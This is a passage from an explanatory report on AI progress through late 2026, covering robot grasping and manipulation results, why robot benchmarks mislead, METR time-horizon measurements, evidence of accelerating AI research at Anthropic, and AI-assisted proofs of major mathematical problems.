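Astra did worse on other tasks. It folded cloth successfully in two of four attempts on one arm, and completed 9 of 23 navigation and search tasks with a wheeled robot. It failed all 11 attempts to insert a plug into a socket. Eleven attempts are too few to rule out a true success rate as high as about 28%, but even that would be far too low for useful work.

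Plug insertion failed for several reasons. The cameras had a poor view of the pins and the socket, and the arm often could not reach a position with a better view. Astra also sometimes gripped the plug without checking whether it could insert it from that grip. A first miss could push the plug hard against the socket and trigger a protective stop, which usually ended the attempt, whereas in simulation Astra could have tried again.

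Astra solved a similar problem when it had a second arm. One arm was holding a flower above a vase, but the camera on its wrist had no view of the opening. Astra moved the other arm until its wrist camera had a view of the opening, then put the flower in. People who record examples by guiding a robot seldom do this, because they can see the scene directly. A model trained only to copy such recordings would have little chance to learn it.

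### Twenty thousand unfamiliar objects

Methods for training robots specifically to grasp also kept improving. In *Dr. Grasp-RL*, Xu, Sun and Zou (2026) trained a simulated arm with a five-fingered hand on 418 objects and tested it on more than 20,000 others. A grasp counted as a success only if the hand lifted the object at least 18 cm and held it there for more than two seconds.

They used reinforcement learning, as QT-Opt had, but started training near the end of the task. At first the simulated hand was close to a good grasp, so it could earn a reward just by closing its fingers and lifting. As its success rate rose, the program moved the starting point earlier in the task, first with the fingers open, then with the hand further away, and finally with the object in a random place. A version that started without good grasps succeeded on under 10% of new objects, even with extra rewards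 to guide it.

The full method produced a "teacher" policy with a 92.1% success rate on 5,031 new objects. The teacher relied on information that a real robot would not have, such as exact contact forces. A "student" policy learned to imitate it without that information and succeeded 88.1% of the time. About 71% of the student's attempts succeeded at the first touch, and another 17% succeeded after the hand lost contact and tried again.

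The range of shapes is far wider than the teams of 2015 to 2018 tested. But performance varied, and the student succeeded only about 70% of the time on a set of 72 household objects. It also needs an exact 3D model of each object and the object's position, neither of which Dex-Net or QT-Opt had. When Xu and colleagues ran it on a real robot, a motion-capture system supplied the position.

### Why the real world is harder

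Timing causes much of the trouble. A person who feels a glass slipping grips it tighter within a fraction of a second. To do this, a robot has to correct its grip 20 to 100 times a second, according to DoNews, but Fable 5.2 can update its plan only once or twice a second. In a test with a real arm, an AI model playing draughts dropped or misplaced pieces 14 times. The usual remedy is to have a fast, simple controller handle the grip while a large model decides what to do, as when Astra supervised π0.5. Someone still has to make the fast controller good enough and decide what happens when it fails between instructions from the large model.

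Robots also lack a good sense of touch. The human hand has roughly 17,000 touch sensors, according to Second Thoughts. Some companies have fitted thousands of sensors into a robot's fingertip, but nobody has made sensors that small that survive heavy use. Astra could not directly measure the load on one robot's hand, so the hand's finger joints jammed during repeated grasps and heated up to 62°C. On that robot, a grasping program that Astra wrote failed all three times, while one written by a person succeeded all three.

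Data for training robots remains scarce, as Zaremba had complained. Language models could start with text from the web, but there is no similar store of recorded grips and forces. A person who guides a robot by hand produces one example at a time, and the recordings may not help with a different robot or task.

Finally, homes and workplaces contain things nobody planned for. Fauna Robotics taught its robot to walk on almost every surface, but one rough, high-friction carpet tripped it up. The SenseTime team reproduced some of this untidiness in a simulated flat where time keeps running while Astra thinks. Astra correctly decided to turn off the burner once an egg had set, but did so about 90 seconds too late, and the egg charred. It opened the fridge to put milk away, then left the door open for almost eight minutes while it carried fruit. It also kept pushing a tap handle that needed turning,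 and the sink overflowed. The team describes only a handful of runs, too few to show how often such things happen, but they include mistakes that a benchmark would miss if it checked only the final state of the room.

### Why robot scores mislead

Astra briefly led the RoboDojo table, but Understanding Robots points out that its lead depended on the mix of tasks. Astra did very well on tasks that needed general knowledge, such as arranging number tiles to form the largest possible number, and badly on those that needed precision. A few more precision tasks could have put another model first. RoboDojo has since ranked systems like Astra separately from models built for robots.

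Most robot benchmarks have only a few dozen tasks because testing robots is slow. People have to put the objects back after every attempt, and the company Pantograph took a day and a half to run 160 trials on six robots. By contrast, researchers can test a language model on hundreds of questions at once. Companies also train robots for particular tasks, so a good score on one task may not carry over even to similar tasks.

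The choice of test tasks can raise a robot model's success rate. NVIDIA's GR00T 2 averaged 95% on 50 tasks after five examples of each, and succeeded in every trial on 37 of them. But according to DoNews, NVIDIA had chosen the 50 from tasks on which models had already reached at least 80% after five examples.

The way a model sends its commands matters just as much. On BEHAVIOR, a benchmark of long household chores, Cai and colleagues found that Astra completed 1% of the tasks when it had to specify the angle of each joint, and 37% when it specified where the hands should go and other software set the joint angles. A reader who saw these scores in successive years might mistake the difference for a huge advance in AI.

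We also know little about some of the best American robots. Most models on the public tables come from universities, Chinese companies or organisations that release their models openly. Companies such as Generalist, Skild and Figure AI mainly publish their own videos and blog posts. So we have no good measure of the pace of robotics as a whole, and the separate scores we do have follow different rules.

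### Years, decades or another ChatGPT

Understanding AI predicts that solving the remaining problems will take "many years — maybe even decades." Besides handling objects, robots will have to generalize to new places without much extra training, work for hours without breaking down, be safe around people, and do longer jobs. Physical Intelligence's most recent model could keep track of up to 15 minutes of past actions by compressing them into text, but rebuilding an engine takes hours.

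Théophile Gervet, president of Genesis AI, thinks robot companies can concentrate on skills that take five to ten minutes and leave long-term planning to general AI models. The combination of Astra and π0.5 partly supports this. But people often discover something partway through a task that changes the rest of the plan, such as a stripped screw, and a planner that receives only a report of whether each step succeeded may miss it.

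Other researchers expect robotics to follow the path of language models, citing the *bitter lesson*, the computer scientist Rich Sutton's argument that general methods with more computation eventually beat methods built on human expertise. In *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, the roboticist Vedder places robots at about the stage language models had reached around 2023, when developers still mainly trained them to imitate examples. Reinforcement learning later made language models much more reliable at mathematics and programming. Vedder is confident that it will also make robots much more reliable, once researchers can build good simulations of real scenes, train robots in them and transfer the resulting policy to the real world.

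Anthropic has some evidence for this view. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the company's models became better at programming a robot dog in a 2026 experiment, and that Anthropic attributed this to general scaling rather than any concerted effort on robotics. But Anthropic wrote that the models had far from solved robotics. They still had trouble moving a beach ball precisely, and the experiment did not test low-level motor control. Astra is weaker evidence for general scaling because, as Vedder notes, its training included first-person video and recordings of people controlling robots remotely. It had not practised on the SenseTime team's robots, but it had probably learned a good deal about robots in general.

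AI may also speed up the research itself. In another experiment, described in a second issue of Import AI (2026), AI programming agents developed policies for real robot arms on their own. The policies reached a 99% success rate on tasks such as sorting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie. If agents can do this cheaply for thousands of tasks, robots might not need to generalize as well as people do. So far, agents have developed such policies for a few tasks at fixed workstations.

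The disagreement is mainly about whether more data and better simulation will reduce the remaining failures, or whether each will need its own engineering, as rare road events did for driverless cars. Scaling has the better record on deciding what to do, and progress there was very fast in 2026. The sceptics have more evidence on contact and reliability, including Astra's 11 failures with the plug. Businesses seem to agree with the sceptics for now. In a Morgan Stanley survey from November 2026, cited by DoNews, only 18% of companies that used robots were satisfied with existing models, five percentage points fewer than a year earlier, and companies had delayed plans to use more robots by about a year.

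### What the early grasping results foretold

Later work supported the methods used in the experiments of 2016 to 2018. Levine and colleagues' robots had done much better when they could correct themselves as they moved, and correction also raised Astra's RoboDojo score and improved Xu and colleagues' hand by 17 points. Mahler, Tobin and their colleagues had trained in simulation to avoid months of robot time, and such training is now the core of Vedder's plan. The early experiments also showed that robots would need a great deal of data to learn even one skill.

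The same experiments were a poor guide to when robots would become reliable. The best-known success rates rose from 66% in 2015 to 96% in 2018, so the failure rate fell from 34% to 4%. Someone who ignored the differences between the tests and expected the failure rate to keep falling by the same factor every three years would have predicted about 0.5% failures by 2021 and 0.06% by 2024. Instead, Physical Intelligence's robot failed almost half the time on Holson's tasks around the end of 2025. It failed more often because researchers had moved on from emptying bins to harder tasks such as peeling oranges, and the old success rates didn't show how much harder those tasks would be.

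They also did not show where a robot's general knowledge would come from. In 2018 the obvious way to make a robot more versatile was to give it more objects and more practice. RT-2 and Astra became more versatile largely by learning from text and pictures, which a forecaster who followed only work on robot arms would have had no reason to expect.

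## Measuring the pace in 2025 and 2026, and whether it has quickened

In 2021 Karnofsky imagined AI mastering tasks that take a person one second, then ten seconds, and so on, but nobody had a scale for measuring such progress. The evaluation group METR published one in March 2025 and found that the length of software tasks the best AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Later measurements suggest that progress has since sped up, at least on tasks whose results a computer can check.

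### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete, in four steps:

1. They collected 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. One takes about three seconds and asks which of four files is a shell script. A nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation, and an eight-hour one is to make a program that tests trading strategies run far faster.
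2. Professionals with about five years' experience attempted most of the tasks, for 2,529 hours in all. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times that successful people took. For tasks that no one had completed under test, the researchers estimated the time.
3. Each AI model attempted each task about eight times, and a program marked the results.
4. For each model, the researchers fitted a curve that gives its chance of success at every task length. The 50% time horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

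The curve has this formula:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

Here t is the length of the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. A typical value of β is 0.6, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

Suppose a model has a 50% horizon of two hours. Each doubling of the task's length multiplies the odds of success by e^−0.6, or about 0.55, so the model succeeds at 35% of four-hour tasks and 65% of one-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon is about 24 minutes, a fifth of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found similar gaps, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

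The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person would need for the task. The AI usually finishes several times faster. Its chance of success also varies between tasks of that length, rather than being about 50% on each. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about two hours 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of the tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

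The people METR timed were also new to each project, so a two-hour task is one that would take a new employee or a freelancer two hours. Someone who knew the project might need far less time.

### From two seconds to sixteen hours

The figures for GPT-2 and o3 in the table below come from Kwa and colleagues, and most of the others from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

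| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds |
| GPT-3.5 | 2022 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 110 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | April 2026 | about 16 hours |

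The series mixes two versions of the test. METR enlarged its set of tasks in January 2026 but made new estimates for only 14 of its 33 models, leaving out the rest, including GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5. METR (2026) reported that the new estimates mostly fell within the margins of error of the old ones.

For the models up to o3, the best-fitting trend has the horizon doubling every 207 days, with a 95% interval of 166 to 240 days. Kwa and colleagues trusted this rate more than the horizon of any single model, because if their tasks are too easy for AI, every model's horizon is too long by a similar factor, which hardly affects the rate.

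The doubling time for 2024 models alone was 143 days. By 2026 a post called *METR Time Horizons* put growth at tenfold a year, or a doubling about every three and a half months. A commenter on the post cautioned that noise might have inflated the latest results, and said that some METR staff thought so too.

Opus 4.6 came out about 295 days after o3. At the original pace, its horizon would have been just under five hours. METR estimated 12 hours, but with an interval of 5 to 66 hours, so this result alone is only weak evidence against the old pace.

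The interval is so wide because METR's longest tasks take people about 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest. That left too few failures to show where its success rate drops below half. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved an estimate of about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

The benchmark was close to saturation when it seemed to show progress speeding up. Longer tasks would fix this, but they are expensive. METR pays programmers at least $50 an hour, so timing one person on a 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000, and Lee doubts that many experienced programmers could take a month away from their jobs.

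### Faster at mathematics than at driving

In July 2025 METR estimated horizons for other kinds of tasks from published benchmark results. Models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more on science questions, mathematics contests and programming, and these were doubling every two to six months. When models had to operate a computer through its screen or use web pages, their horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but growing about as fast.

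Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. METR saw no field in which exponential growth was clearly slowing down, but different rates of exponential growth lead to very different results. Over five years, doubling every 20 months produces an eightfold improvement, while doubling every four months produces an improvement of about 33,000-fold.

The benchmarks probably overrepresent tasks on which AI improves quickly. People tend to build tests that are cheap to run and mark automatically, and developers can use the same kind of marking to train their models. METR also notes that management and nursing, two of the most common well-paid occupations in the United States, depend mostly on skills that these benchmarks don't test.

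Time horizons may not work as a measure for robots. The method works only if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR found that this was barely true of questions about videos, and wanted detailed results from RLBench, a set of robot tasks, to check whether it was true of those. Many of the object-handling tasks that robots fail take a person seconds. GPT-6 Astra failed all 11 attempts to put a plug into a socket, a task that would rank among the easiest on METR's scale.

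### One index from many tests

The *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) is a broader measure. Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks into a single score, using a technique from educational testing for comparing pupils who sat different exams.

The index gives each model a number for its ability, and gives each benchmark one number for its difficulty and another for how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. A computer adjusts these numbers until they predict the known results as closely as possible. Not every model has to take every test, as hugobowne explains in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*. If two models never took the same test, the index can still compare them through other models that took both tests.

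The index's units are arbitrary. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Naam reports in *The Real World vs the Graphs* that, among the models METR tested, a gain of about five points accompanied a doubling of the 80% time horizon. A steady rise in the index therefore corresponds to exponential growth in the horizon.

Epoch AI found that the best ECI score grew almost twice as fast over two recent years as over the two years before, with growth speeding up around April 2024. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested this more carefully by comparing eight curves, ranging from a straight line to one that reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to the earlier data and checked how well the curve predicted the following six months, then added one more result and repeated the process.

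On three of four measures (the ECI, METR's horizon and an index of mathematics tests), accelerating curves predicted better than a single straight line. Overall, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for *reasoning models* and one for the rest. Developers train reasoning models, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out intermediate steps before they answer. These models started with a one-time jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

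Progress on the fourth measure, which is based on a machine-learning benchmark called WeirdML, did not speed up. WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers have not been training models to work under those conditions. It also had only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in pace would have been hard to detect.

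A pair of straight lines means that the pace rose once and then held steady. But on each measure, some curves that keep getting steeper predicted about as well. The data of April 2026 were not enough to distinguish the two possibilities, which lead to very different forecasts for 2027. The three measures that sped up also rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers.

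### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Public data leave out the models that companies have not released. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff examined Anthropic's internal records to find out whether the company was improving its models faster than before, and how much AI was contributing. They had access to test scores for unreleased models, records of computation and staff numbers, internal surveys, and about 15 interviews with key employees. Anthropic withheld information in a few cases because it considered it too sensitive. Thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes the METR report at length.

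METR's main measure was Anthropic's own version of the ECI. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. After weighing all its evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure was 1.3 or 3 times.

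The unreleased models affected the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. An earlier estimate that excluded the newest models was 1.7, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Thezvi notes that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that Mythos was a one-time jump and the pace was otherwise unchanged.

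METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the pace to quicken. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration, though it called this very uncertain. On a simple reading, AI supplied four-fifths of the rise from 1 to 1.9, so the pace would have been about 1.2 without it. Anthropic's researchers still directed the work and used AI mostly as an assistant. METR saw no sign of a shortage of ideas, computation or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but its view of such obstacles had changed several times during the study.

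The figure of 1.9 depends on the earlier rate as much as on the recent one. METR acknowledges that Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow. If the normal rate had been a third higher, the same recent progress would be a speed-up of only 1.4. Naam thinks much of the acceleration in the public record came from Anthropic catching up with its rivals, which would not make the best AI in the world improve faster.

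Revenue figures illustrate the problem. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that leading AI companies' combined revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. But OpenAI's revenue had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic's tenfold. Combined growth sped up because Anthropic made up a larger share of the total, even if neither company was growing faster than before.

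Outsiders cannot check most of METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted METR's roughly 100-page report, removing most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

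Two things make the conclusion easier to trust. METR was free to state its overall conclusions and to say where they rested on hidden evidence. Its team also had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, so wishful thinking is unlikely to explain the finding. The news site KSL reports that METR judged that a risk report Anthropic had published in August understated the acceleration.

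### Feeling faster and being faster

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures than METR. In informal polls, those who used the most capable internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR, which had learned from experience that such impressions can be very wrong, treated these answers as very weak evidence.

Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* reports a trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers. They completed 246 tasks in software projects they had worked on for five years on average, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they had expected it to cut their time by 24% and believed afterwards that it had cut it by 20%.

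The trial was small, and it tested early-2025 tools on people who already knew their code very well. METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the same programmers and 47 new ones. The new programmers appeared to take about 4% less time with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 15% less to 9% more.

METR (2026) thinks the real gain was probably larger, because programmers were leaving out of the experiment the tasks that benefit most from AI, since they might have to do them without it. This made the effect so hard to measure that METR began redesigning the study.

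The programmers in the first trial were wrong by a factor of about 1.5 (1.19 ÷ 0.80). The same error would reduce 12 only to 8, so it would not explain the gap between 12 and 2. A better explanation is that only some parts of the work get faster. A researcher who writes code in minutes may still wait days for an experiment. If a team does 55% of its work 12 times as fast and the rest at the old speed, it finishes everything only about twice as fast.

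### Half the time, and only in software

When METR published its result for Mythos in May 2026, many people on social media took it as a sign that superhuman AI was very close. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that success half the time is a low bar and that the main problem with such AI has always been reliability.

He is right about the bar. With a 50% horizon of 16 hours and the typical steepness of METR's curve, the 95% horizon is about 32 minutes and the 99% horizon is under five minutes. Even these figures assume the curve keeps its shape at high success rates. METR does not report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks to measure one.

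The choice of success threshold makes little difference to the pace. Up to o3, the 80% horizon doubled every 204 days, almost exactly as fast as the 50% horizon. The two diverged briefly at the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports that Opus 4.5 set a record of nearly five hours at 50% success, but that its 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, about the same as older models'. Mythos then reached 3.1 hours at 80%, about seven times as long as Opus 4.5 and about a fifth of its own 50% horizon, which is the usual ratio. Some of the gain may come from METR's change of tasks between the two tests.

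Marcus also objected that the chart covers only software, and he saw no evidence that Mythos was an important step towards broad superintelligence. METR largely agrees that its test is limited, and expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Kwa and colleagues found that AI did worse on "messier" tasks, such as those where it gets no clear feedback or has to look for information, but its scores on these tasks were improving at a similar rate to its scores on less messy ones.

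His last objection was to people who extend the line indefinitely. He argued that a baby that doubles its weight in four months will not keep doing so until adulthood. This is a fair reply to extrapolating for decades, but it gives no date for the slowdown. The horizon doubled almost 15 times between GPT-2 and Mythos.

### Hours on a benchmark, minutes at work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, measured how often coding agents succeeded at real tasks that researchers had given them. An AI system judged whether the agent had succeeded and estimated how long a person would have needed. From January to July, success rates generally rose at several task lengths. But in over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, a person had stepped in at least once.

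OpenAI also found large differences between kinds of work. Agents had become good at writing code, monitoring experiments and fixing faults in the company's computing systems. Some teams that held office hours to help researchers with technical problems noticed fewer visitors, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a tiny part of agents' output.

OpenAI updated these figures in November with a revised method and a longer series, and Google published a similar chart for a single period. Naam used both to argue that the benchmark charts are badly misleading. He calculates that AI reaches 80% success on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, even after adjusting for unclear instructions and faulty tools. The horizons inferred from the ECI are roughly six and nine hours, or 41 and 33 times as long.

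Much of this gap comes from whose time is counted. METR bases its task lengths on how long people new to a project take, while the tasks at OpenAI and Google are done by researchers who know their projects well. When Kwa and colleagues measured this difference on repairs to METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. The AI's success rate was about what the contractors' times would predict, and lower than the maintainers' times would predict.

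If the same ratio holds at OpenAI, 16 minutes of a researcher's time equals between 80 minutes and almost five hours of a contractor's. The gap then shrinks from 33-fold to between about twofold and sevenfold. This conversion is rough because it relies on a small set of repairs at one organisation. OpenAI also estimated its task lengths, while METR timed people on most of its tasks.

Some of the remaining gap probably reflects a real weakness in AI. METR found that AI's performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. Code can pass every test and still be too badly organised to use. Naam's measure is also more useful for a company deciding how much of an experienced researcher's work it can hand over to AI.

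He also argues that real-world progress is slower. From June to October 2026, the length of tasks that OpenAI's agents could complete with 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's trend. The difference between researchers' and contractors' times cannot explain the slower growth, because a constant factor does not affect a growth rate.

A change in the tasks might explain part of it. OpenAI's researchers choose what to delegate, and they have been delegating longer and harder work as the agents improve. If a two-hour job in October is harder than a two-hour job in June, the success rate will rise more slowly than the agents' ability. Four months is also a short period. OpenAI could separate these effects by giving the same real tasks to successive models.

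### Better AI or more money?

According to Naam's summary, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the speed-up at Anthropic, and they leave open how much came from AI.

This can be consistent with METR's conclusion, because the only kind of spending METR confidently ruled out was faster growth in the computation used for training. A company can also spend more on researchers, data or experiments. METR had records of staff numbers and of spending on AI agents, but Anthropic redacted so much that outsiders cannot see how METR separated these effects.

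The two explanations also overlap, because AI assistance costs money. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 worth of computation a day on coding agents, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over 250 working days. An economist might count this as increased spending, while METR would count the resulting progress as AI's contribution.

If the pace depends on budgets growing ever faster, it will slow when investors stop providing the money. If better AI reduces the cost of each further improvement, progress could keep accelerating without such growth in spending. METR considers this a significant risk. One year of data from one company is not enough to show which is happening, especially since its spending and its models both changed greatly during that year.

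### The record against *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, the scenario that Kokotajlo and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published in 2025, describes coding agents that speed up AI research until it produces superintelligence. It therefore makes predictions about the length of tasks that agents can complete and the speed of research.

On task length, AI is behind the scenario. According to Naam, the scenario's chart projected that by late 2026 AI would complete software tasks that take people months, and by the end of 2027 tasks that take them more than a year. Naam cites Benjamin Todd's estimate that the best models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours, which is less than a quarter of the 167 hours in a working month on METR's scale. Todd inferred this from Anthropic's capability index, and it is longer than anything METR has measured directly.

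AI may be ahead of the scenario on research speed. Thezvi writes that a twofold speed-up in autumn 2026 puts Anthropic several months ahead. That comparison relies on METR's estimate, and if the true speed-up is 1.3-fold, the lead probably disappears.

These results are compatible, because agents can speed up research without completing month-long projects alone. Researchers at OpenAI, for example, ran more experiments with the help of agents that still needed frequent correction. The scenario may have underestimated how useful such agents would be.

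If so, they later made the same error in a stronger form. The *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, published in December 2025, predicted that AI would fully automate coding about three to five years later than their previous model had. This was in large part because they expected AI to speed up research less before it fully automated coding. Eleven months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had doubled while people were still directing the work.

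## Where AI had passed the best humans by late 2026, and where it had not

Time horizons and capability indexes measure how fast AI is improving, but people in 2021 were arguing about whether machines would soon surpass humans. By late 2026, AI had surpassed the best mathematicians at proving many difficult theorems and had matched a team of professional forecasters. No one had shown that it could do most paid projects without help, and robots were far worse than ordinary workers at handling objects.

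### A fluid that reaches infinite speed

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each for solutions to seven problems, called the Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one of them by the summer of 2026. Another concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which engineers use to predict how air, water and blood flow. The equations treat a fluid as a continuous substance rather than as separate molecules. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly always stays smooth, or whether its speed can grow without limit in a finite time, which they call a blowup.

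On 8 September 2026 OpenAI released a proof that blowup can happen. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes a fluid that starts at rest until a smooth outside force sets it moving. A vortex spirals inward and stretches out, speeding up without limit while the fluid's total energy stays finite. The problem doesn't allow an infinite force, which would make infinite speed easy to produce. In this example the terms for acceleration, pressure and friction become enormous, but they cancel so exactly that the outside force stays smooth.

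OpenAI's staff chose the problem and managed the search, and AI agents found the proof. On 1 September, after hearing rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, the staff set an unreleased model to work on all the open ones and a few easier questions. About 100 agents took some 50 hours to show that a fluid without friction can blow up with no outside force. The staff then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the frictionless solution, and shared the most useful ideas between groups. A group of about 10,000 agents finished the proof 88 hours after the start. OpenAI estimated the computing cost at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*.

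GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. Lean's kernel, a small program, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that the kernel, unlike a language model, applies fixed rules literally and does not guess.

The agents also built on human ideas. The mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had produced blowups by combining an infinite series of well-behaved flows. Each flow needed only a smooth force, but the combined force was too irregular to meet the prize rules. AI overcame that last obstacle.

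Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the problem for about a year with several AI models, including OpenAI's. Buckmaster suggested that OpenAI might have benefited from their work. OpenAI denies having seen that work, but cannot rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. On 20 November, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the two announced their own, stronger solution, which needs no outside force.

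### The Riemann hypothesis

Alpöge made a bigger announcement the same day, about the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, which have no divisors except one and themselves. Primes seem to turn up irregularly, but a formula gives roughly how many there are below a given number. There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion, and the formula is off by only about 38,000. The hypothesis implies that this error never grows much faster than the square root of the number. Riemann stated it in terms of the zeta function, which takes complex numbers as input. He proposed that every point where the function equals zero, apart from the negative even integers, lies on a single line.

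Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that mathematicians had already proved hundreds of results by assuming the hypothesis, so the proof settled those too.

Alpöge worked with Anthropic's model Claude for about six weeks, according to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), and contributed more of the mathematics than OpenAI's staff seem to have for Navier–Stokes. In his note on the proof, quoted in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he set out to combine two ideas from a simplified version of the problem and guided Claude to the matching situation in the real one.

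He wrote that Claude "far outpaced" him from there. Stepanov had earlier proved the counterpart of the hypothesis for function fields, which are number systems built from polynomials, by using multiplicity, the number of times a function is zero at the same point. Multiplicity is hard to imitate with whole numbers, but Alpöge and Claude did so with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude worked out how long the chain should be.

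Alpöge does not yet understand all of the proof. Hindustan Times' *The Most Famous Problem in Math Was Just Solved by AI* adds that he has not revealed his prompts or how much computation he used, so outsiders cannot tell exactly who did what. Anthropic reports that when Claude was asked earlier to prove the hypothesis, it failed but accidentally produced a different new result.

The proof was 17 million lines of Lean code, far more than anyone could read. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) describes how volunteers checked it within a day. Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics. Dozens of people ran Alpöge's code without errors, and two separate tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement. Several independent checkers then confirmed every step, working on an exported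 copy so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere.

Five days after the announcement, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic used Claude to produce a version of only about 76,000 lines. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that this version also passed the checks.

### Two problems in optimization

On 24 November OpenAI released solutions to the two big open problems in optimization. Both concern *linear programming*, the search for the best choice within fixed limits, such as how much of each product a factory should make from the materials it has. The possible choices form a shape with flat sides and one dimension for each product. If there is a best choice, at least one corner of the shape is a best choice. The widely used simplex method searches for such a corner by moving along the edges from one corner to the next.

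In 1957 Warren Hirsch proposed that the number of edges separating any two corners of a shape is at most its number of sides minus its number of dimensions. For a cube the limit is 6 − 3 = 3, which is the distance between opposite corners. Huiberts recounts in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that Francisco Santos found a shape in 2010 that breaks the limit by about 5%. Mathematicians then asked whether the distance at least stays below some polynomial in the number of sides n, such as n² or n³, and OpenAI's system proved that it does not.

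This means that no version of the simplex method that visits only exact corners can always be fast. The result matters little in practice, because real programs use tricks such as slightly shifting the limits. The smallest shape in the proof has 10^(10^19) dimensions, according to an answer Huiberts got from an AI.

The other result is a new algorithm for linear programming. Earlier methods that were guaranteed to be efficient could need more arithmetic steps when the numbers in the problem had more digits. The new one has a limit on steps that depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

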